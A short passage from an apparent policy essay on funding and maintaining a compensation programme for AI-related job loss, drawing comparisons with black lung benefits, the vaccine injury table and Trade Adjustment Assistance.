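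How a compensation program is funded affects how hard each claim is fought. A miner's former employer usually has to pay black lung benefits itself, so it has a reason to contest the claim. Vaccine makers pay the same tax regardless of the outcome of any one claim. An AI fund financed by a general levy would give employers less reason to dispute claims over individual layoffs, though the companies paying the levy would lobby over which occupations to list.

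Somebody would also have to update the list as AI changed. In 1995 federal officials took a seizure disorder off the vaccine table for the whooping cough vaccine, and families who filed later had to prove that the vaccine had caused it. A government that wanted to shrink an AI programme could shorten its list, much as Reagan's officials shrank TAA by refusing petitions. Changes to a published list would be easier to see, though.
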